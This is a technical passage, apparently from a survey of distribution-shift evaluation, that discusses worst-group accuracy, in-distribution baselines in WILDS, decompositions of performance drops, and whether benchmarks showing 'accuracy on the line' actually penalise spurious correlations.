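*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) tested rebalancing with more groups. Its image datasets apply artistic styles to photographs, with each class mostly in one style. In tests of seven methods on eight datasets with between 4 and 144 groups, subsampling and reweighting groups stayed competitive with Group DRO, although the ranking of methods changed with the number of groups. With 144 groups, none of the methods that train without group labels significantly beat ERM on any dataset.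 Mussard and colleagues suggest that variety itself makes ERM fairer, but a noisier minimum across groups could also make differences between methods harder to detect.

More recent scores on CivilComments cannot all be ranked together. A diagnostic in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 44.0% for the lowest group, non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, using a classifier that took about a minute to fit. In Marchenko and Somov (2026), *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the general-purpose language model Gemma 3 12B reached 66.5% with a plain instruction. However, that study averages the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic comments for each identity before taking the minimum. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) keeps the original minimum over 16 groups.

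### Who sees the group labels

A method can use group labels during training, only in validation, or not at all. Group DRO needs them for training. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a first model briefly without group labels, then trains a second one, also without them, with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. But in their experiments, Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in validation even for JTT and ERM, to pick the model with the best worst-group accuracy.

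Using group labels to select models has a large effect. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10.4 and 24.4 points, depending on the method. Averaged over the four datasets, ERM fell from 73.5% to 57.9% and Group DRO from 80.5% to 65.6%. ERM with group labels only in validation therefore beat Group DRO with group labels only in training by 7.9 points. A table that describes both JTT and ERM as needing no group labels can hide most of the benefit they got from those labels.

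*Change is Hard* (2023) reports results separately for the three levels of access to group labels. If validation examples have no group labels, it selects models by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels. If group labels are available throughout, it selects models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, so these are oracle results that show the best each algorithm could reach.

Published baselines may also come from different protocols. *ProME* (2026) sorts its competitors by access to group labels but takes their scores from the original papers. Such scores can differ widely even for ordinary training (ERM), whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 85.5% in the study by Idrissi and colleagues and 64.9% in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025). A method that scored 79% would be 6.5 points below the first baseline but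 about 14 points above the second.

### Fixing the groups in advance

A designer has to define the groups before seeing results, because the definition can change which group is worst. Koh and colleagues published the accuracy of one Group DRO model on all 16 groups. The table combines the accuracies of the two label groups for three of the identities, either as a plain average (balanced accuracy) or as an average weighted by the number of comments.

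| Comments mentioning | Non-toxic | Toxic | Balanced accuracy | Weighted by comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% | 80.9% | 90.4% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% | 75.9% | 74.5% |

The worst of the 16 groups is toxic comments that mention Christians, at 69.2% accuracy. Among the eight identities, the worst is LGBTQ by balanced accuracy and Black by plain accuracy. Comments that mention Christians have the highest plain accuracy of the eight, even though they include the worst of the 16 groups. Someone who chose among these definitions after seeing the results could raise the score by 5.7 points without changing the model.

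The groups used in training should also be chosen without using test results. Koh and colleagues balanced their later models on mentions of Black identity because, among non-toxic comments in the test set, an earlier model had performed worst on those mentioning that identity. The choice is reasonable, and validation data might well have led to it too, but it let test results influence the design of a method.

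Even well-chosen groups miss some failures. About 60% of the training comments mention none of the eight identities, so similar comments in the test set belong to no group, and a failure in a subset that nobody recorded would not show up either. The data within a group can also change. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), an existing method called PDE had slightly better worst-group accuracy on CelebA than the paper's own method, but PDE's score dropped by about 34.7% when the minority group contained a different mix of people.

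### The statistics of a minimum

The lowest observed accuracy tends to be below the lowest true accuracy, because taking a minimum favours groups with bad luck. Suppose $G$ groups have $n$ test examples each and the model's true accuracy is $p$ in all of them. The number of correct answers in a group, $K$, then follows a binomial distribution. The lowest observed accuracy is at least $k/n$ only if every group has at least $k$ correct answers. If the groups are independent, this has probability $P(K \ge k)^G$, and summing over $k$ gives the expected minimum:

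$$\mathbb{E}[A_{\text{worst}}] = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} P(K \ge k)^G \approx p - e_G \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The approximation replaces the binomial with a normal distribution. As in the calculation for search budgets, $e_G$ is the expected maximum of $G$ standard normal draws, so the expected minimum is $-e_G$. For 16 groups, $e_G$ is 1.77. With 100 examples per group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100}$, or 4 points, so the expected minimum accuracy is 80 − 1.77 × 4 = 72.9%. The exact sum gives 72.7%. With 400 examples per group, the standard error halves to 2 points and the expected minimum rises to 76.5%.

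| Groups | 100 examples each | 400 examples each | 1,600 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75.9% | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| 16 | 72.9% | 76.5% | 78.2% |
| 100 | 70.0% | 75.0% | 77.5% |

In every cell the model is equally good for all groups. Mussard and colleagues derive a similar decline but replace $e_G$ with $\sqrt{2 \ln G}$, which is accurate only for very large numbers of groups. For 16 groups of 100 it would predict 70.6%.

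Solving the approximation for $n$ gives a minimum group size of $e_G^2\, p(1-p)/b^2$ examples to keep the expected error below $b$. With 16 groups at 80% accuracy, that is about 1,250 examples per group for an error of 2 points and 5,000 for 1 point. This assumes that all groups have the same true accuracy, which is the worst case. If one group is far below the others, it will nearly always be the observed minimum, and the score will have little bias. The smallest CivilComments group has 520 test comments, which gives a standard error of 2 points at 70% accuracy.

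Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow for a group chosen because it scored lowest. For any one group, the chance that its measured accuracy falls more than 1.96 standard errors below its true accuracy is 2.5%. For the lowest of 16 groups of equal size and true accuracy, it is 1 − 0.975¹⁶, or 33%. Widening the interval to 2.95 standard errors each way corrects for having 16 groups, but with 100 examples per group the interval is then ±11.8 points. The standard deviations between training runs in the CivilComments table do not measure this uncertainty, because every run used the same test comments.

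Worst-group scores from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on every group would have an expected worst-group score of about 77.9% on four groups of 400 examples and 72.9% on 16 groups of 100, although both test sets have 1,600 examples. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that sampling error also inflates measures of the spread between groups. In one of their simulations, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%, but the observed accuracies vary with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The usual 95% bootstrap interval, which comes from repeatedly resampling the data, never contained the true variance of zero in 1,000 trials. Resampling adds noise to the sampling error already in the data. After Lum and colleagues subtracted both, the interval contained the true value in 99.7%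 of trials.

Small domains distort a low percentile, even though it does not keep falling as a benchmark adds domains. In the Amazon task, each domain is a reviewer, and each test reviewer has 75 reviews. ERM's accuracy averaged 71.9%, with a 10th percentile of 53.8%. Koh and colleagues calculate that if every reviewer had the same true accuracy, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 65.4%. Sampling error would therefore produce 6.5 points of the 18.1-point gap between the average and the 10th percentile.

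Comparing many methods adds another selection effect, because the winner is chosen partly by luck. Marchenko and Somov compared an initial instruction for a language model with 36 alternatives on CivilComments. The best alternative improved worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 equally good instructions would gain on average by chance. When they resampled the test data, the original worst group stayed the worst less than half the time. On MultiNLI, 17 of 22 optimised instructions significantly improved accuracy over the whole test set. When the same examples were randomly divided into ten groups, typically none significantly improved the lowest group accuracy. Adding groups makes real improvements harder to detect unless the test set grows too.

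Noise also affects model selection. Mussard and colleagues propose selecting models by the mean accuracy of the three worst validation groups, while still reporting the single worst group on the test set. Compared with selecting by the single worst validation group, this gave better test results on five of six datasets with 64 groups, including a rise from 84.2% to 94.2% on birds. With 16 groups, it helped on only three.

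### Mislabelled and difficult groups

The worst group may have a low score because its labels are wrong. Label errors especially affect groups defined partly by label, since a mislabelled example also ends up in the wrong group. Suppose crowdworkers wrongly marked as toxic 1% of the harmless comments about other religions. The test set has 2,980 comments labelled non-toxic in that category and 520 labelled toxic, so about 30 of the 520 would be harmless. A perfect classifier would then score only about 94% on the toxic group. Checking the labels is the direct remedy, and the hierarchical-ambiguity study includes a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels.

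Koh and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may disagree more about some identities, which could explain part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. A group can also be difficult with perfect labels, for instance if its comments rely more on irony. Training a separate model on each group would show what accuracy is achievable, but comments that mention Black identity make up less than 4% of the training data, too few for such a model to do well. Low worst-group accuracy therefore shows that a model does badly on a group, but not that a better training method would fix it. Comparing methods on the same groups is safer, because the difficult or mislabelled examples are the same for every method.

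### The cost to other groups

A higher minimum can come with lower accuracy for most groups. Suppose model A scores 70% on one group and 90% on three others, and model B scores 71% on the first group and 72% on the other three. B ranks higher on worst-group accuracy, though it is 1 point better on the first group and 18 points worse on each of the others.

Actual trade-offs on CivilComments are milder. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14.0 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points, which is about 3,100 more mistakes on 133,782 test comments. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Worst-group accuracy counts a wrongly flagged comment and a missed toxic one equally, but a website may consider one worse than the other. The methods that balanced mentions of Black identity did slightly better on comments that mention it but worse on some others,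 including harmless comments about LGBTQ people.

The minimum can also hide an improvement for the group that started with the lowest score. Marchenko and Somov tested instructions for detecting toxic comments in six languages. One instruction raised balanced accuracy in Amharic, originally the worst language, by 6.1 points. The German score fell slightly and became the new minimum, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. They recommend reporting the change for the initially worst group alongside the change in the minimum. The Amharic gain did not carry over to two other language models.

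A benchmark can keep worst-group accuracy as its main score and still show these losses by publishing the average, all the group accuracies and the group sizes. It can also limit in advance how much average accuracy a method may give up. Under a limit of 2 points, Group DRO, with 70.0% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, would not qualify, while the version that balanced only the labels, with 69.1% on the worst group and 90.2% on average, would just pass.

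## The in-distribution baseline: how much of a drop the shift caused

A drop from ID to OOD accuracy may partly reflect harder test data, so measuring the effect of the shift itself requires a second comparison.

Suppose a tumour detector scores 90% on held-out slides from its training hospitals and 70% on slides from a new hospital. A second detector, trained on slides from all these hospitals, including the new one, scores 75% on the new hospital's remaining slides. By this comparison, the shift caused only 5 points of the 20-point drop. The other 15 remain even after training on the new hospital's slides, perhaps because its tumours are smaller and harder to see.

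Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these quantities by training one model on each domain. Let $A_{P \to Q}$ be the accuracy of a model trained on distribution $P$ and tested on $Q$. Then

$$\underbrace{A_{P \to P} - A_{P \to Q}}_{\text{source drop}} = \underbrace{A_{Q \to Q} - A_{P \to Q}}_{\text{target drop}} + \underbrace{A_{P \to P} - A_{Q \to Q}}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}$$

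A shift can hurt a model even when its score rises, because the new domain may be easier. Suppose a model scores 70% on its own domain and 85% on a new one, while a model trained on the new domain scores 90% there. Measured against that second model, the shift caused a 5-point drop.

Calderon and colleagues measured both drops across more than 14,000 shifts, with 21 language models and seven tasks. For fine-tuned models, the difference in difficulty explained at least 75% of the variation in the source drop on five tasks. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because that difference is one of the source drop's two parts, but the target drop also varied less on every task. The clearest exception was a task in which models identify which aspects of a product a review judges. Large models lost 22 to 24 points on average on that task, and the difference in difficulty explained only 27% of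 the variation.

If every domain serves equally often for training and testing, the differences in difficulty cancel and the average source drop equals the average target drop. The same is true of leave-one-domain-out averages on PACS if the ID average weights all four styles equally, but not of a benchmark with one fixed test hospital.

Difficulty also depends on the model. *OODBench* (2026) compared nine vision-language models' performance losses on OOD examples with their losses on examples chosen for being hard. The losses varied more between models on the hard examples (variance ratio 4.6, p = 0.02). Nine models is a small sample, but the result is a reason to measure the ID baseline again for each type of model instead of reusing a published figure.

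### Five ways to measure ID performance

Koh and colleagues define five baselines, which differ in how much labelled data they need from the test domains.

| Baseline | Source of the ID score | Data needed | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | A model trained and tested on the test distribution | A second labelled set from the test domains, as large as the usual training set | With less training data, the ID score is too low and the gap too small |
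| Mixed-to-test | A model trained on both distributions and tested on the test distribution | Enough labelled test-domain data for some training as well as testing | One model has to fit both distributions, which can make the gap too small |
| Train-to-train | The usual model, tested on held-out data from the training domains | Nothing from the test domains | Differences in difficulty can make the gap too large or too small |
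| Average | The usual model's average score, set against its worst-group score | Nothing extra | Groups that are hard or have noisy labels widen the gap |
| Random split | A model trained and tested on a random division of all the data | Nothing extra | The test data change, and some test domains may still be absent from training |

WILDS describes test-to-test as the cleanest comparison in principle but uses it for none of its ten datasets, because most of the labelled data are in the training sets. For mixed-to-test, it usually replaces training examples instead of adding to them, so that a larger training set can't explain the improvement. It also tunes all models on OOD validation data, which slightly lowers the ID scores and so understates the gaps.

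A model trained on the test domain can rely on a shortcut that works only there. In the 10% domain of Colored MNIST, such a model learns to reverse the colour rule and scores 90%. If half the training data come from the 90% domain instead, colour becomes useless and the best model relies on the digit, scoring 75%. A model that follows colour as in the 90% domain scores 10%, so its gap is 80 points under test-to-test and 65 under mixed-to-test. For a benchmark meant to reward ignoring colour, 75% is the better reference because reaching 90% requires using colour.

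### The gaps in WILDS

Koh and colleagues report the following gaps for ordinary training (ERM):

| Dataset | Metric | Baseline | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | F1, averaged over species | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Tumour patches | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Cell images | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Molecules | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
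| Wheat heads | Accuracy, averaged over sessions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Online comments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Satellite land use | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Satellite wealth | Lower of two correlations | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Amazon reviews | 10th percentile of accuracy | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
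| Code completion | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

The drops for new cameras (16.0), new wheat fields (13.7) and new molecules (7.2) don't show which shift does the most harm. The wheat figure compares two models on the same images, while the wildlife figure compares one model on two sets of images. Koh and colleagues defend the wildlife baseline by arguing that neither set should be much harder, because they assigned cameras to the sets at random. But the F1 score averages over the species that appear in a set, and the species differ between sets. The wildlife gap is only 4.1 points in accuracy, compared with 16.0 in F1. On the validation cameras, the accuracy gap is larger than the F1 gap, at 19.8 points compared with 11.4.

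The molecule figure uses a different scale, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the rare active molecules above the inactive ones. The random split of the molecule data leaves some molecular families with no training examples, so Koh and colleagues expect the true gap to be larger.

Changing only the baseline can halve a gap or nearly double it. The table includes two tasks from the genomics dataset that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS. In each task, a model predicts where a protein (MAX or JUND) binds to DNA in a new type of cell.

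| Task | Train-to-train gap | Gap to a model trained on test-domain data |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads | 25.9 | 13.7 (mixed-to-test) |
| Satellite land use, worst region | 26.0 | 16.3 (mixed-to-test) |
| Tumour patches | 22.9 | 11.9 (mixed-to-test) |
| Cell images | 6.0 | 9.9 (mixed-to-test) |
| MAX binding, liver cells | 23.3 | 12.6 (test-to-test) |
| JUND binding, average over cell types | 11.2 | 19.5 (test-to-test) |

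On the wheat task, image difficulty and distribution shift both reduce accuracy, in proportions that vary by session. Including images from a Kansas session in training raised accuracy on that session from 48.9% to 73.3%, so most of the problem there was unfamiliarity. Doing the same for an Arizona session raised accuracy from 16.0% to only 34.7%. Leaves hid many of the wheat heads in those photographs, and strong contrast made the rest harder to find.

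The 26.0-point satellite gap understates the 36.8-point loss in Africa, because Africa was not the worst region in the training years. For tumours, the 93.2% baseline comes from new patches on slides used in training, so the 22.9-point gap includes the effects of both new slides and a new hospital. The 11.9-point gap avoids this problem but is probably too small, because only one slide from the test hospital went into training.

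In the cell images, a model has to identify which genetic treatment the cells received, and the domains are batches of experiments. The test batches were slightly easier because they contained fewer cells of a rare type on which the model does badly, so the train-to-train baseline understated the drop caused by the shift. For JUND, a model trained on a single cell type did better than one trained on several, so the 19.5-point gap includes the performance lost by using one model for all the cell types.

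The choice of in-distribution baseline doesn't change how methods rank by OOD score on a common test set, but it matters when researchers rank methods by the size of their gap or report how much of the gap a method closes. On code completion, IRM has a smaller gap than ERM (3.0 points versus 7.5), but ERM is 3.6 points more accurate on unseen repositories. A 5-point gain on the wheat task would close 36% of the mixed-to-test gap but 19% of the train-to-train gap.

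### Changed inputs or a changed relation to the label

The baselines estimate how much of a drop better training data could recover. They do not distinguish a model that meets more hard inputs from one that meets familiar inputs with different labels. For a fixed model, let $R_P(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$ when labels follow the training distribution $P$, and $R_Q(x)$ the expected loss when they follow the test distribution $Q$. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from a division into two parts:

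$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{changed inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}$$

This fails if some test inputs never occur in training, because $R_P$ has no value for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid the problem by comparing labels only on inputs that are reasonably common in both sets. They define a shared distribution $S$ with density proportional to $p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x))$, and split the drop into three parts:

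$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard but familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}$$

Suppose a model uses only age group to predict whether a person has a job. It predicts "no" for people under 25 and "yes" for everyone else.

| | Training state | Test state |
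|---|---|---|
| Share of people under 25 | 75% | 25% |
| Error rate, under 25 | 5% | 15% |
| Error rate, 25 and over | 25% | 35% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 30% |

The shared distribution gives each age group half the weight. Its average error is 15% with the training state's labels and 25% with the test state's, so the changed relation between inputs and labels accounts for 10 points of the 20-point drop. Changed inputs account for the other 10, with 5 from the step between the training and shared distributions and 5 from the step between the shared and test distributions.

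A model retrained in the test state would still predict "no" for the young and "yes" for the rest, and would also score 70%. The shift therefore caused none of the drop according to the test-to-test baseline. The two methods disagree because only the baseline changes the training data. A large changed-relation term can mean that the labels have become less predictable from the recorded inputs, in which case more data of the same kind will not help.

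The densities $p$ and $q$ are unknown for real data, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an example comes from the training or the test set. If the two sets are equally large, each example's weight is the estimated probability that it comes from the other set. The weighted average losses on the training and test sets then estimate $\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]$ and $\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]$, respectively. This method requires enough labelled test data to evaluate a model, but not enough to train one.

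The method was tried on employment data with shifts whose causes were known, and then on the satellite task from WILDS. The table gives each part of the drop in percentage points.

| Shift | Hard but familiar inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education omitted | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
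| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ERM | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In each employment test, the largest term matched the known cause and indicated a remedy. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. When the training data had no one over 25, new data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data had few older people, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

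DANN uses unlabelled test images to learn features that look alike in training and test data. For the satellite task, Cai and colleagues applied the decomposition to each network's learned features instead of the raw images. DANN reduced the loss from changed inputs, but the same features then related differently to the labels in training and test data, and the total drop was nearly the same as ERM's (7.0 points against 7.4). A method can therefore align features without improving accuracy.

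The method assumes that the training and test inputs overlap and that the classifier estimates its probabilities well. The proof for the confidence intervals makes the stronger assumption that every input could have come from either set, which is false for a 60-year-old if the training data include no one over 25. The loss must also be an average over examples, so the decomposition does not apply to the wildlife F1 score or worst-group accuracy. The choice of $S$ is partly arbitrary, although Cai and colleagues reached similar conclusions with other choices.

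Later papers use and refine the decomposition. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies it to a pretrained model for tabular data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* looks for subgroups with large losses and then for the variables behind those losses, while *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of features that accounts for a changed relation. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changed relations are common in tables because important variables are often missing, as education was in the Maryland example, whereas image shifts mostly change the inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the lack of overlap still leaves the existing measure of a changed relation ill-defined, and proposes a replacement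 that researchers can estimate from finite samples with a guaranteed error bound.

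## Whether the shift penalises spurious correlations

A drop in accuracy, even after correction for harder test data, does not show that a shift penalises spurious correlations. The shift can lower every model's score and still leave a model that uses a spurious correlation ahead of one that does not.

On Colored MNIST's usual training domains, a model that uses only colour scores 85% on average, and one that uses only the digit's shape scores 75%. If colour still matches the label in 80% of test images, the colour model falls to 80% but still beats the shape model, so the benchmark rewards the shortcut. The shape model scores higher only if colour matches the label in fewer than 75% of test images.

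Many models fall between these two. Let $q$ be the share of test images in which colour matches the label, and let a model follow colour on a random share $w$ of images and shape on the rest. Its accuracies are

$$A_{\text{ID}} = 0.75 + 0.10\,w, \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = 0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,w$$

When a model gains a point of ID accuracy by relying more on colour, its OOD accuracy rises by half a point if $q = 0.8$ but falls by 6.5 points if $q = 0.1$, as in the actual test domain. A plot of many models' ID and OOD accuracies can therefore give some evidence of whether a shift penalises a shortcut.

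### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, made such plots with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each dataset they trained many models on the same distribution, then tested each one on new data from that distribution and on shifted data. On many datasets the points lay close to a straight line after a probit transformation of both axes:

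$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, which stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies bunch together. Researchers call the linear pattern "accuracy on the line". The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in transformed OOD accuracy that the line explains.

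| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.44 |

On several of these datasets, different hyperparameters, longer training or more training examples moved models along the line but not off it. On the tumour dataset, which had no such line, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

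Effective robustness is a model's height above the line that ordinary models define:

$$\rho(f) = A_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b\big)$$

Suppose $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0$. A model with 90% ID accuracy should then score 81.5% on the shifted data, so if it scores 85%, its effective robustness is 3.5 points. A second model with 95% ID accuracy should score 87.5%. If it scores 87%, its effective robustness is −0.5 points, even though it is more accurate than the first model on the shifted data. The measure also requires a line that predicts shifted accuracy from ID accuracy. Wildlife photographs have two such lines, one for pretrained models and one for the rest, and the tumour dataset has none.

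Miller and colleagues also describe a simple setting in which a line must appear. Two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common, and the inputs in each form a round Gaussian cloud with mean $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$,

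$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $\theta$, so the last term almost vanishes and all classifiers lie near one line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. This holds because the direction of the shift is unrelated to the features the classifiers use. When a shortcut reverses, the shift lies along one of those features, and the argument no longer applies.

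### ID accuracy as the route to OOD accuracy

Many researchers took these plots to mean that the best way to improve OOD accuracy is to improve ID accuracy. In 2022, Wenzel and colleagues advised people who want robust models that "the main focus should be to improve the ID classification error". Miller and colleagues were more cautious, writing that better ID accuracy reliably brought better OOD accuracy on shifts where the plots showed a line, but that it was unclear whether this was the only or best way to improve OOD accuracy.

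There are several good reasons to follow the advice. It assumes only that most of the gain from improving models by the usual means comes from features that still work after the shift, so it can be sound even if models sometimes use shortcuts. The evidence covers very different kinds of model and includes real changes of year and camera. In the example above, raising ID accuracy from 90% to 95% adds 6 points of OOD accuracy, whereas no algorithm in DomainBed's first comparison beat ERM by more than one point on average. A developer can also measure ID accuracy without any data from the hospital that will later buy the software.

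### Misspecified benchmarks

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) interpret the same pattern differently in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They call a benchmark misspecified if it is supposed to test robustness to spurious correlations but its shift does not make those correlations harmful. A model that uses every correlation in the training data then does well on the test data too. If so, ERM does well because the tests are easy, and its results are not evidence that shortcuts are harmless.

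They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. In an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo describe one such condition in words. The non-causal correlations must reverse in the test data, or their signal-to-noise ratio must fall far enough.

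A two-feature version of the Gaussian setting shows how far is enough. Let a stable feature have mean $my$ and a spurious one mean $sy$, both with variance 1 and independent of each other within each class ($m$ and $s$ are positive). In the test data the spurious feature has mean $s'y$ and variance $\tau^2$. The most accurate rule in training weights the two features by $m$ and $s$. A model that uses only the stable feature scores $\Phi(m)$ before and after the shift, so the shift penalises the spurious feature if

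$$\frac{m^2 + s\,s'}{\sqrt{m^2 + s^2\tau^2}} < m$$

With $m = s = 1$, the test accuracies are:

| Spurious feature in the test data | Model using both features | Stable feature only |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Link 30% weaker ($s' = 0.7$) | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Same mean, twice the standard deviation ($\tau = 2$) | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| No link ($s' = 0$) | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Link reversed ($s' = -1$) | 50.0% | 84.1% |

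If the noise stays the same, the break-even point is $s' = 0.41$, so the link can lose more than half its strength and still help. A benchmark with a large correlation shift therefore may not penalise shortcuts. Ye and colleagues estimated nearly as much correlation shift for ImageNet-V2 as for Colored MNIST, yet ImageNet-V2 has one of the tightest rising lines that Miller and colleagues found.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most failed because they showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were well specified. They suggest that designers of future benchmarks look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break an existing correlation. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the study, reports that the team also found spurious correlations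 to be a concern in the CivilComments data.

Colored MNIST penalises reliance on colour in one of its three splits, the one that holds out the domain where colour matches the label in 10% of images. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) tested a version of this split with only zeros and ones. ERM's accuracy fell from 90% to 10% under the shift, while a method that reweights the data to break the link between colour and label scored 75% with and without the shift. Whether the shift does harm also depends on the training domains. When *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) added a training domain in which colour matches the label in only 20% of images, the worst domain's accuracy came much closer to the median.

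ERM came last on *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark built to test reliance on spurious correlations, 7.30 points behind the best method on average. This supports the view that DomainBed's near-ties partly reflect its datasets. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmark results have cast doubt on the promise that causal modelling makes AI generalise robustly. Causal methods try to use only features that influence the label. If a benchmark never penalises the use of other features, ERM's success on it is weak evidence against these methods.

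However, a benchmark can show a rising line without being misspecified. Suppose all models follow colour on a fifth of images and differ only in how accurately they read shape on the rest. As that accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, ID accuracy rises from 65% to 77% and accuracy in the 10% domain rises from 50% to 62%. The points form a rising line, even though each model would score higher in that domain if it ignored colour. The line disappears under a harmful shift only if the models differ enough in how much they use the shortcut.

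### Inverse correlations on real data

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations because their models did not vary in ways that would reveal them. They took ten networks that the WILDS team had trained on the tumour data and retrained only the last layer of each, with ten random seeds and for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. Among models built on the same network but trained for different numbers of epochs, those with higher ID accuracy usually had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

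The ID accuracies of these models lay close together, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty that pushed each to rely on different features. The models trained this way covered a wider range and made the inverse pattern obvious. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs, the pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy.

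Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between ID and OOD performance on four of five further datasets. In one, a language model sorts research abstracts into 172 categories and is tested on abstracts from a different period than those it was trained on. Another is Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy as the OOD score. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common the pattern is. It also does not prove that a trade-off is unavoidable, because on the tumour data the best published methods, which add knowledge of the task, exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in Teney and colleagues' experiments.

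Their results do show that selecting models by ID accuracy can discard the best OOD models, and that studies which select this way cannot detect the problem. *Spawrious*, for example, reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. But every method had been tuned for ID accuracy and scored 98% to 99% on it, so there was almost no variation in ID accuracy to correlate with OOD accuracy.

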